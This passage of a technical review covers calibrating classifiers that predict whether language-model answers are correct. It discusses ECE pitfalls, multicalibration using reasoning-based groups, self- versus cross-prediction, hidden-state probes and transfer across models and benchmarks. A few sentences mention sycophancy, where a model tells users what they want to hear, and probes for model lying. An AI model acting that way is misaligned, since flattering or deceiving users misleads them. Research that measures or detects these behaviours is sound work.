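A correction can also harm a classifier that is already well calibrated. Xiao and colleagues tested several methods, including spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve made of a few joined pieces. They applied them to single-model classifiers that judged Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The classifiers had been trained with different batch sizes, and small batches had made some of them overconfident. Xiao and colleagues held out 5% of the graded answers, or about 700, to fit the corrections. The table shows the resulting ECE.

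| Correction | Batch size 1 | Batch size 4 | Batch size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| Platt scaling | 0.102 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.032 |
| Spline calibration | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

Every recalibration method helped the overconfident classifiers, but Platt scaling and isotonic regression made the best-calibrated one worse. These two methods also worsened the calibration of multi-model classifiers on TriviaQA. Averaged over eight generators, Platt scaling raised ECE by 0.013 and isotonic regression by 0.005, while spline calibration and temperature scaling lowered it by less than 0.003.

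Platt scaling's poor results are surprising, because setting A = 1 and B = 0 would have left the scores almost unchanged. Xiao and colleagues may have fitted the curve to the probabilities instead of the log-odds, in which case no values of A and B would leave every score unchanged. For example, a curve that leaves 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 unchanged would turn 0.8 into 0.88. Anyone who finds that Platt scaling hurts a good classifier should check whether the curve was fitted to the log-odds before giving up on the method.

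### Why ECE can mislead

ECE depends on how claims are grouped into bins, which varies between papers. *Beyond ECE* (2026) describes 15 bins of equal width as the usual choice, while *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses 10. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin, while a narrow bin may contain too few claims to estimate accuracy reliably. For the five example claims, ECE was 0.04 with two bins and 0.32 with a separate bin for each claim.

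The choice of bins matters most when scores cluster at a few values. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 mostly stated confidences such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge could move many answers into a different bin. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. A trained classifier's scores are usually more spread out, so its ECE should be less sensitive to the choice of bins.

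Some equal-width bins also end up nearly empty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this by putting the same number of answers in each bin. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) increases the number of bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted model of how accuracy depends on the score. To estimate the average absolute gap, the fitted model only has to show correctly whether scores near a given value are too high or too low.

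None of these methods removes the effect of sample size. ECE adds up the absolute gaps between score and accuracy, so chance differences never cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the claims are divided equally among ten bins, its expected ECE is about 0.10 with 100 test claims and 0.017 with 3,500. Doubling the number of bins raises these figures by about 40%.

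Xiao and colleagues' MMLU test had 3,511 claims. On Llama3.1-8B's answers, the single-model classifier had an ECE of 0.017 and the multi-model classifier had one of 0.023. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE close to these on a test of this size, so the difference is no reason to prefer the single-model classifier.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is much less reliable when measured on a small test set. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly drew between 50 and 500 examples from a dataset of 771 and recalculated ECE each time, and the results varied far more in the smaller samples. A developer can estimate the uncertainty in its own ECE by repeatedly resampling its test set with replacement.

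Scores that carry little information can also have a low ECE. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), Platt scaling often reduced a variant of ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but the Brier scores remained high. The paper therefore recommends temperature scaling, which preserves the order of the answers. Platt scaling also preserves it if its slope A is positive, so this isn't a good reason to prefer temperature scaling. The Brier scores may have remained high because the original scores separated right from wrong answers poorly, which rescaling can't fix.

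### When two large errors cancel out

The corrections above treat all claims with the same score alike. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example of what this can hide. They had Qwen3-8B answer MMLU questions with a chain of thought, estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and then corrected the probabilities separately for each topic.

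Among computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. The classifier therefore looked well calibrated. Fedorova and colleagues then split these answers by whether the reasoning had seriously considered more than one option:

| Reasoning | Answers | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | About 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
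| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | About 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The paper gives the number of answers only for the second row, but the numbers for the other two can be calculated from the percentages. The scores were about 26 points too high for the first group and 14 points too low for the second.

The 50.0% comes from only 34 answers, so its standard error is almost 9 points. The gap between the groups would still be unlikely to arise by chance if someone had chosen this comparison in advance. But the MMLU data had 39 topics, each with ten questions about the reasoning and several score ranges, so a striking example would be easy to find, and the typical error is probably smaller.

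### What multicalibration requires

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within each of several groups, which may overlap. A question about medical regulations, for example, can belong to both medicine and law. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) points out that this overlap rules out fitting a separate correction for each group, because an answer in two groups would get two different scores.

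For a group g, Fedorova and colleagues measure the calibration error as

K(g) = Σ_v P(score = v | g) × (v − accuracy of claims in g with score v)²

The sum covers every score v that the classifier gives. It resembles ECE, but it uses squared gaps and counts only claims in the group. If μ(g) is the group's share of all claims, the classifier is multicalibrated to a tolerance α when every group satisfies

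K(g) ≤ α / μ(g)

Dividing by the share gives small groups a looser limit. With α = 0.001, the typical gap between score and accuracy can reach about 4.5 percentage points in a group that contains half of all claims, and about 32 points in a group that contains 1% of them. The scores for a rare but dangerous topic could therefore be badly wrong even though the classifier meets the definition.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applies multicalibration to language models. It corrects an existing confidence score so that it better matches accuracy within groups of answers, such as those on the same topic, without changing the model that produced the answers. Fedorova and colleagues add groups based on the chain of thought.

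### The algorithm, step by step

The greedy algorithm that Fedorova and colleagues use corrects one set of claims at a time:

1. For each group and each score, find the claims in that group with that score, and compare the score with their accuracy.
2. Square the gap and multiply it by the share of all claims in this set. The result is the patch value.
3. Take the set with the highest patch value and change its score to its accuracy.
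4. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

Each correction lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by exactly the patch value. In practice, scores rarely repeat, so a developer has to round them first.

An example from the paper has three equally common kinds of claim, here called X, Y and Z. X is always correct, while Y and Z are always wrong. The initial scores are 0.2 for X, 0.9 for Y and 0.2 for Z. One group contains X and Z, another contains only Y, and the tolerance α is 0.2.

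The claims in the group {X, Z} all score 0.2, but half of them are correct. The squared gap between score and accuracy is 0.3² = 0.09, and the group makes up two thirds of all claims, so its patch value is 0.09 × 2/3 = 0.06. The group {Y} has a score of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0, so its patch value is 0.81 / 3 = 0.27. The algorithm therefore changes Y's score to 0.

It then stops, because the error of 0.09 in {X, Z} is below the limit of 0.2 / (2/3) = 0.3. X still has a score of 0.2 although it is always correct. X's large error and Z's smaller one partly cancel out, as the errors did in the computer-security answers.

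If we add a third group that contains only X, its error is 0.8² = 0.64, which exceeds its limit of 0.6. After the algorithm corrects Y, this group has the highest patch value, 0.64 / 3 = 0.213, so the algorithm changes X's score to 1. Z keeps its score of 0.2 because the remaining error is within the tolerance.

| | X | Y | Z | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Initial score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.497 |
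| Final score with two groups | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.227 |
| Final score with the added group | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.013 |

Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the final Brier score only if they reveal errors that the original groups miss. Even then, the score may not fall. In one example, X is always correct and starts with a score of 0.2, Y is always wrong and starts at 0.8, and Z is correct 60% of the time and starts at 0.2. If the only group is {X, Y}, the algorithm corrects the scores of X and Y and ends with a Brier score of 0.133.

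Adding a group that contains all three claims makes the result worse. The best first correction is now to raise X and Z together from 0.2 to 0.8, their average accuracy. Y already scores 0.8, so all three claims then have the same score. The errors in both groups are within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops, with a Brier score of 0.32. A developer therefore has to test added groups on new data instead of assuming that they help.

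### Making groups from the reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues grouped chains of thought using ten yes-or-no questions they wrote about visible properties of the text. One is whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty about the answer or about a fact needed to choose it. Another is whether it treats at least two answers as plausible and gives some reason for each. A third is whether it revises an earlier claim or checks a key step by another method. They excluded superficial signs, so the word "wait" counts as a correction only if the model changes something.

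Another language model, Gemma4-31B, answered the ten questions for each chain of thought. Its input was the reasoning alone, without the original question, reference answer or correctness label. Across 14,609 test answers from four datasets, it found explicit uncertainty in 7,723 and several plausible answers in 6,566, but an unresolved contradiction in only 402.

Qwen3-8B's reasoning about Toyota would probably fall into the first of these groups, since it includes the possibility that some sources might give 1957. It is less clear whether it contains enough support for 1957 to count as considering several plausible answers. The algorithm can still work with such borderline cases if the labelling model labels them consistently, and the reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, because the algorithm needs only groups in which the scores are systematically wrong.

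Clustering the questions by meaning gave 27 to 42 overlapping topic groups per dataset. The initial score was Qwen3-8B's P(True) for its own answer, computed without the reasoning as input.

### Results on four datasets

The MMLU and MMLU-Pro datasets have multiple-choice questions. TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers, and many of PopQA's questions are about obscure subjects. The table shows Brier scores on answers not used for fitting. The first row can be calculated from Qwen3-8B's accuracy on each dataset.

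| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score equal to the accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Initial score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning for all answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

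Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups reduced the Brier score by 11.3% on MMLU, 15.0% on MMLU-Pro, 12.4% on TriviaQA and 4.5% on PopQA. The first three reductions are clearly larger than the sampling error. The reduction on PopQA is only 0.005 in absolute terms, and each of the two scores has a standard error of 0.004. But both methods scored the same answers, so the difference between them is probably more precise than those standard errors imply.

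On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, ordinary histogram binning was barely better than giving every answer the same score, so the initial score contributed little and the reasoning groups improved a weak predictor. They would probably help less with a classifier like Xiao and colleagues', which reads the full response and may already have learned that hesitant reasoning often goes with wrong answers. Fedorova and colleagues prefer to use the reasoning as groups because this keeps scores calibrated within topics and works with any initial score. A developer could also use a classifier that reads the reasoning and then calibrate its scores by topic. Comparing the two approaches would show which is better.

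The labelling model may also contribute its own knowledge. Gemma4-31B wasn't given the questions, but a chain of thought usually repeats enough of the problem to identify it. If Gemma could detect that an answer was wrong, it might have been more likely to label the reasoning as uncertain. Smaller labelling models gave smaller gains. On MMLU, the Brier score with both kinds of group was 0.112 with Gemma4-31B, 0.121 with Qwen3-8B and 0.124 with Qwen3-4B. This is consistent with larger models contributing more knowledge, but they may also just read the reasoning more accurately.

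Leaked knowledge can't explain all of the improvement, because some of it remains without a labelling model. Fedorova and colleagues tested this by forming groups from the length of the reasoning and the frequency of three kinds of phrase, such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". Combined with the topic groups, these gave Brier scores of 0.118, 0.148 and 0.171 on the first three datasets and 0.113 on PopQA. This version achieved about 60% of the improvement from the ten questions on the first three datasets, and about 20% on PopQA.

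The reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics when the algorithm had no topic information. Compared with ordinary histogram binning, they reduced the average topic error K from 0.027 to 0.018 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.022 to 0.017 on TriviaQA. Correcting for topics directly gave 0.015 and 0.014. A likely reason is that hesitant reasoning is associated with similar scoring errors in many subjects. In six MMLU topics the paper examines, ordinary histogram binning gave scores that were too high for answers with explicit uncertainty and too low for the rest.

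PopQA is an exception. The reasoning groups reduced its average topic error only from 0.041 to 0.032, while the topic groups reduced it to 0.009. Someone who needs reliable scores for particular subjects should therefore include those subjects as groups.

### What group calibration leaves out

All these hallucination results come from one generator, Qwen3-8B. A model that doesn't express its uncertainty, or that writes "perhaps" even when it isn't uncertain, might need different questions. The method also needs graded answers to questions like those users will ask, which Fedorova and colleagues call its most significant limitation. If users ask about politics and the graded answers are all trivia, the groups' accuracies may not apply.

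The algorithm also doesn't guarantee calibration where groups overlap. In the paper's own example, it calibrates computer-security answers as one group and answers that considered several options as another, which doesn't guarantee calibration for computer-security answers that considered several options. Their scores may well improve, because the errors follow a similar pattern in other topics, but a guarantee would require adding the overlap as its own group.

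Combining MMLU's 39 topics with the ten questions would produce 390 groups. The test set has 4,126 MMLU answers, and many of the groups would contain only a few. Splitting each group further by score would leave too little data to measure accuracy. Using more groups can reveal more errors, but each correction is then based on fewer graded answers.

### What a calibrated score means for one claim

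About 75% of computer-security answers with scores near 0.75 were correct, but of those whose reasoning weighed several options, 50% were correct. An answer in the smaller group also belongs to the larger one, so both figures accurately describe a group that contains it. Splitting the smaller group again, for instance by whether the model had checked its choice, could give a different figure.

The most specific group a claim belongs to contains only that claim. To be calibrated on groups this small, a classifier would have to give every correct claim a probability of 1 and every incorrect claim a probability of 0, which would require knowing all the answers. Two classifiers can both be calibrated on larger groups and still give the same claim different probabilities. The one with the lower Brier score on similar claims is usually the better one to rely on, because it separates correct from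 incorrect claims more sharply.

Even the better score can't show whether a particular answer is correct. Half of the roughly 34 computer-security answers that weighed several options were correct, so rejecting them all would discard about 17 correct answers. Someone who accepts many claims with a well-calibrated score of 0.8 should expect about one in five to be wrong, but can't tell from the score which ones.

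## Does it work on other language models and other datasets?

A correctness classifier can classify answers from a new language model about as well as a classifier trained for that model, although the evidence comes from only two models not used in training. New datasets are harder because, although the classifier may still rank the answers well, its probabilities can be far off until a developer corrects them with graded answers from the new dataset.

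### What a fair test holds out

When several generators have answered the same questions, randomly splitting the graded answers can put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets, as it could with the classroom data. The developer should therefore keep all answers to a question in the same set.

To test a classifier on a new generator, the developer has to leave all of that generator's answers out of the training data. Leaving out its whole model family is better, because related models share training data and probably many mistakes. To test on a new dataset, the developer has to leave the whole dataset out of both training and fitting corrections to the scores. Benchmarks with different names can still overlap. For example, MMLU-Pro reuses many MMLU questions with more answer options, so training on one and testing on the other is an easy test.

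The test should also include a classifier that sees only the question, because subject matter alone can be a strong predictor of whether a claim is correct. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, reduced questions to their names and nouns and found that these still accounted for much of the predictive performance on factual questions. A classifier that has mostly learned which subjects a generator answers correctly may predict poorly on a dataset about other subjects. Xiao and colleagues report this baseline for MMLU, but not for their tests on held-out generators or a new dataset.

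### Does a model judge its own answers best?

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own correctness and each other's, to test whether a model can predict whether its own answers are right better than other models can. If it could, each generator would need a classifier built on that same generator. The table shows AUROC on MMLU and adds Qwen2.5-72B's answers to the earlier comparison, which covered only Llama3-70B's.

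| Classifier built on | Qwen2.5-72B's answers: question only | Full response | Llama3-70B's answers: question only | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen2.5-72B was a better classifier than Llama3-70B in every comparison, even on Llama3-70B's own answers. The two models have the same number and size of layers, so fine-tuning should affect them similarly. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about whether their own answers are correct.

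These figures mix self-knowledge with general skill. To separate the two, one can compare the average AUROC when each model classifies its own claims with the average when each classifies the other's. Each model is the classifier once and the generator once in both averages, so differences in their skill cancel out.

With only the question as input, self-prediction averages 0.755 and cross-prediction averages 0.743. Self-prediction is also slightly higher for two pairs of smaller models (0.729 against 0.720, and 0.738 against 0.733). These gaps are about the size of the sampling error, so they are at most weak evidence that self-prediction has a small advantage.

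With the full response, the direction reverses, and cross-prediction scores higher than self-prediction. For the large models, cross-prediction averages 0.830 and self-prediction 0.813. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, cross-prediction scores 0.797 and self-prediction 0.783. This is likely because a model often gives a wrong answer when its parameters encode that answer as right, so it tends to accept the same answer when judging it, while another model may have better information.

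Fine-tuning could in principle have removed some of a model's ability to judge its own answers, so Xiao and colleagues also had five models judge one another without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers. Its AUROC was lowest on its own answers (0.794) and highest on Mistral-7B's (0.844).

### Do hidden states contain private information?

A model might encode information about its own errors that fine-tuning on text doesn't bring out. Ashuach and colleagues looked for this information with probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each probe predicted whether a generator would answer a question correctly. Its input was the hidden states of either the generator or another model as it processed the question, without the answer.

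On the full test sets, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the generator's own. The only exception was Gemma, whose own hidden states gave a small advantage on factual questions.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a signal private to each model. Any two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions, so evidence that Llama will answer correctly is usually evidence that Qwen will too.

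To remove this effect, they tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The generator's own hidden states now did better on factual questions. When they added Qwen3-32B as a further outside model, the three smaller generators kept an AUROC advantage of 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which they interpret as a sign of each model retrieving facts from its own memory. There was no advantage in mathematics.

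This is reasonable evidence that some private information exists, but the gap overstates its practical value. Choosing only questions on which the two models disagree makes the outside model's signal misleading, because whenever Llama gets one of these questions right, Qwen gets it wrong. In ordinary use, the same signal would be helpful about four times out of five. A developer can't pick out these questions without grading both models' answers.

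The two studies are therefore consistent. Both found little difference on ordinary test sets, and Ashuach and colleagues found a small private signal on a selected subset. Their probes had no access to the response, so the results don't show whether the signal would improve a classifier that reads the generator's answer and reasoning.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) also finds a limited role for private information. It attributes most of the "hidden knowledge" that probes find to miscalibrated output probabilities, which a developer could correct without reading the hidden states. The remainder, which no such correction could recover, added between 0.008 and 0.076 to AUROC.

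Related studies test whether models can predict their own behaviour, which is a different task, and their results are mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model predicted models' behaviour from a record of their past behaviour better than the models themselves did from the same record (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on examples of their own and each other's behaviour, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

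*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped other models predict its behaviour more than an outside model's explanations did, even when the outside model was stronger. This is encouraging for correctness classifiers that read the generator's reasoning, because if a model writes down some of its private information, any classifier can use it.

### Generators the classifier has never seen

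Language models have little advantage in predicting whether their own answers are correct, so one classifier might also work for models outside its training data. Xiao and colleagues tested a classifier trained on several models' answers on MMLU answers from two models it hadn't been trained on. They compared it with classifiers trained separately for each of the two, using about 10,000 graded answers per model.

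| Method | Phi-3-mini: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Qwen3-32B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own P(True) | 0.682 | 0.042 | 0.643 | 0.870 | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Single-model classifier | 0.787 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| Multi-model classifier, generator held out | 0.800 | 0.017 | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.029 | 0.877 |

On Phi-3-mini, the multi-model classifier was 1.3 percentage points more accurate, a difference of about 46 of the 3,511 test claims, although it had not trained on any of that model's answers. On Qwen3-32B, the two classifiers were about equally accurate. A developer who already had the multi-model classifier could therefore have skipped grading either model's answers for training.

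Phi-3-mini is the more convincing case because no Phi model generated any of the training data. Qwen3-32B is from the same family as Qwen3-8B, which was one of the eight models that generated the training data and is also the model the classifier is built on. But Qwen3-32B is a reasoning model and much larger than the classifier, so it was still a hard test in some respects.

Two generators are too few to show how often transfer fails, and both answered the same kind of exam question the classifier was trained on. Some generators may be harder to judge, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet may have been in the classroom study.

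The classifier also receives the generator's name, which may carry little information for an unfamiliar model. Xiao and colleagues tested how much the name matters using a version that saw only the question, the chosen letter and the name, because the wording of a full response could reveal the generator. Removing the name made this version's predictions only modestly worse.

Without the generators' names, the multi-model version still beat the single-model one, with an AUROC of 0.847 compared with 0.810. Most of its advantage in ranking answers therefore doesn't depend on the names. Including a name could make its predictions worse if a company updates a model without renaming it, because the classifier would still apply the old version's track record.

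### From exam questions to trivia

Xiao and colleagues then applied the multi-model classifier trained on MMLU to answers from TriviaQA. The table also includes the multi-model classifier trained on TriviaQA. Llama3.1-8B apparently generated the answers, since the untrained results match those the paper reports elsewhere for that model.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained "yes" probability | 0.827 | 0.155 | 0.839 |
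| Single-model, trained on TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Multi-model, trained on TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.029 | 0.905 |
| Multi-model, trained on MMLU | 0.828 | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| Multi-model, trained on MMLU and recalibrated | 0.844 | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The transferred classifier ranked answers as well as the single-model classifier trained on TriviaQA, though it had a slight advantage because it was trained on eight generators. Moving between datasets lowered AUROC by only 0.009 relative to the multi-model classifier trained on TriviaQA.

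The probabilities degraded much more. ECE was 0.105, over four times that of the single-model classifier, and accuracy was almost the same as with no training. Recalibration on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced ECE to 0.031 and raised accuracy to 0.844. The classifier had kept most of its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same probability of being correct.

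The training method transfers to new kinds of data more easily than a trained classifier does. Xiao and colleagues trained new classifiers on Spider, a benchmark of database queries, using queries generated by six language models. On Qwen2.5-7B's queries, the multi-model classifier had a higher AUROC than the single-model version (0.891 vs. 0.838) and a similar ECE (0.033 vs. 0.031). This shows that the method works beyond ordinary-language questions and answers, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained on exam questions can judge database queries.

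### What happens when fewer claims are correct

As with the balanced *AutoHall* data, a classifier's scores depend on how common correct claims were in its training data. Suppose their share was π in the old dataset and is π′ in the new one. If nothing else has changed, the odds for every claim change by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If the share of correct claims falls from 80% to 40%, the overall odds fall from 4 to 2/3, or to one sixth of what they were. The claim's odds should fall by the same factor, from 9 to 1.5, which makes the score 0.6. By the same formula, 0.5 should become 0.14 and 0.99 should become 0.94. Every score falls but the order stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

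"Nothing else has changed" is a strong assumption. It means that correct and incorrect claims each look the same as before, and only their proportions differ. Often the claims also look different, and then the classifier's predictions can adjust without intervention.

For example, suppose answers with hesitant reasoning are correct 50% of the time and all others 90% of the time. If hesitant answers make up a quarter of the old dataset and three quarters of the new one, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Scores of 0.5 for hesitant answers and 0.9 for the rest are still perfectly calibrated on both datasets, so lowering them to account for the drop in accuracy would make them too low.

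### Do base rates explain the TriviaQA result?

Xiao and colleagues don't report how many of Llama3.1-8B's answers were correct on either dataset, so readers can't check this directly, but they can estimate how large a change would be needed. Classifiers that saw only the question were 68% to 70% accurate on the model's MMLU answers. A rule that accepts every answer should be no more accurate than those classifiers, so probably at most about 70% of the answers were correct.

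Take 70% as the starting point. A calibrated classifier with an AUROC of 0.89 would then give correct claims an average score of about 0.83 and incorrect ones about 0.39, assuming that the log-odds in each class follow a bell curve. If only 51% of the claims in a new dataset were correct, the average score would be

0.51 × 0.83 + 0.49 × 0.39 ≈ 0.61

That is about 0.10 above the true share, close to the reported ECE of 0.105. A rise to about 89% correct would produce a similar error in the other direction, but such a rise is very unlikely. Accepting every TriviaQA answer would then have been more accurate than using the classifier trained on that dataset, which was 84.4% accurate.

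It also seems doubtful that the share of correct claims fell to 51%. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.895 would be about 81% accurate if half the claims were correct, not 84.4%. Base rates may explain some of the increase in ECE, but probably not all of it.

The question format is another plausible cause. MMLU questions have four options, so a generator that guesses is right about a quarter of the time, and even the most doubtful answers should get a score near 0.25. A guess at an open trivia question is almost always wrong, so the scores for doubtful answers to those questions would need a larger correction than the formula gives.

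Xiao and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by fitting a single shift to the log-odds of the transferred scores. If that lowered ECE to about 0.03, a change in the base rate would be enough to explain the result. If it didn't, the relation between score and accuracy must have changed in some other way.

### Twelve transfers between benchmarks

Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections to Qwen3-8B's P(True) on one benchmark, froze them, and tested them on the other three. They report the model's accuracy on each benchmark, which makes base rates easier to examine. Qwen3-8B answered 83.3% of the questions correctly on MMLU, 75.4% on MMLU-Pro, 62.0% on TriviaQA and 21.1% on PopQA.

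For the topic groups, they assigned each new question to the old benchmark's topics. For the reasoning groups, they asked the labelling model the same ten questions as before. The table gives the Brier scores. The first column of results, calculated from the accuracies above, is for a forecaster that gives every answer a score equal to the old benchmark's accuracy.

| Fitted on → tested on | Old accuracy as constant score | Histogram binning | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
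|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro → MMLU | 0.146 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| TriviaQA → MMLU | 0.185 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.526 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| TriviaQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.204 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| PopQA → MMLU-Pro | 0.480 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| MMLU → TriviaQA | 0.281 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
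| MMLU-Pro → TriviaQA | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
| PopQA → TriviaQA | 0.403 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.553 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro → PopQA | 0.461 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 0.334 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |

Differences in base rates explain much of the loss for ordinary histogram binning. Its errors are large where accuracy differs widely between the two benchmarks, and they are mostly close to the constant forecaster's errors. The clearest exception is the move from TriviaQA to MMLU-Pro, where binning did worse than the constant forecaster (0.255 compared with 0.204). The same P(True) score must therefore correspond to different accuracies on these two benchmarks, for reasons beyond the difference in the overall share of correct answers.

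A correction fitted on one dataset can make scores on another dataset worse. Histogram binning did worse than the uncorrected scores in five of the twelve transfers, all involving PopQA. The correction that used both kinds of group did worse only once, from PopQA to MMLU, where its Brier score was 0.269, compared with 0.233 for the uncorrected scores.

The reasoning groups transferred much better than the topic groups. Adding them to the topic groups lowered the Brier score in all twelve cases, and using only the reasoning groups lowered it further in eleven. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that the old topics may fit the new questions poorly, while a criterion such as whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty means the same thing everywhere.

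Reasoning groups can also adapt to a change in accuracy, as in the example of hesitant answers. Their average topic error K on TriviaQA was 0.018 after fitting on MMLU-Pro and 0.017 after fitting on TriviaQA itself, even though accuracy on the two benchmarks differed by 13 percentage points. Probably more of the TriviaQA reasoning showed doubt, which lowered the scores without any new labels.

A harder baseline to beat is a constant score equal to the generator's accuracy on the new benchmark, which a developer could estimate from a small graded sample. Its Brier score ranges from 0.139 on MMLU to 0.236 on TriviaQA. Transferred histogram binning never beat this baseline, and the topic groups beat it once. The reasoning groups beat it in eight of the twelve transfers, and their four failures all involved PopQA. Without labels from a very different dataset, even the best of these methods can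 be less informative than the generator's overall accuracy on that dataset.

These results again come from one generator. The labelling model's own knowledge of the answers may make the reasoning groups appear to transfer better than they would if a smaller model did the labelling. The experiment recalibrates an existing score, so it doesn't show how well a classifier trained on the full text would transfer between these benchmarks.

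### Detectors that read hidden states

Probes have a longer record of failing on new datasets, which Orgad and colleagues helped establish in 2024. According to Vazhentsev and colleagues, Orgad's group found that information about truthfulness was concentrated in particular tokens and layers, but methods of this kind often struggle outside the domain they were trained on.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and transferred poorly, and that combining several of them didn't fix the poor transfer. The paper concludes that a model probably represents truth in incompatible ways for different tasks.

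Later results suggest this is too pessimistic. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. One probe trained on a form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones. Yet a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every dataset. The domains apparently share a common signal that a probe trained on one narrow task may miss.

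Similarly, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes trained on a single task failed on others, but training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. Both results concern datasets similar to some in the training mix, so they are weaker evidence that classifiers will work on an entirely new kind of claim.

Probes sometimes work better when trained on a different kind of data from the test set. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally ranked Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Simple statements may work better because each is plainly true or false, and because a probe trained on them is less likely to learn the quirks of exam questions.

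Transfer also depends on the model whose hidden states the probe reads. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved probes between three datasets and compared their accuracy with that of always predicting the more common outcome. For a Llama model, the probes beat that rule by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and 15.2 points on the others. For a Gemma and a Qwen model, the transferred probes were less accurate on average than the rule. Successful transfer with one model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will transfer with another.

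Training on several datasets also helped Xiao and colleagues' text classifier slightly. They trained one multi-model classifier on MMLU and TriviaQA together and compared it with versions trained on each dataset alone. For Llama3.1-8B, AUROC rose from 0.890 to 0.898 on MMLU and from 0.905 to 0.910 on TriviaQA. ECE stayed about the same on MMLU but rose from 0.029 to 0.046 on TriviaQA. Some of the AUROC gain may come from having about twice as many graded answers. The higher ECE suggests that a classifier for several kinds of question may still need a separate correction for each.

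## What can the scores be used for?

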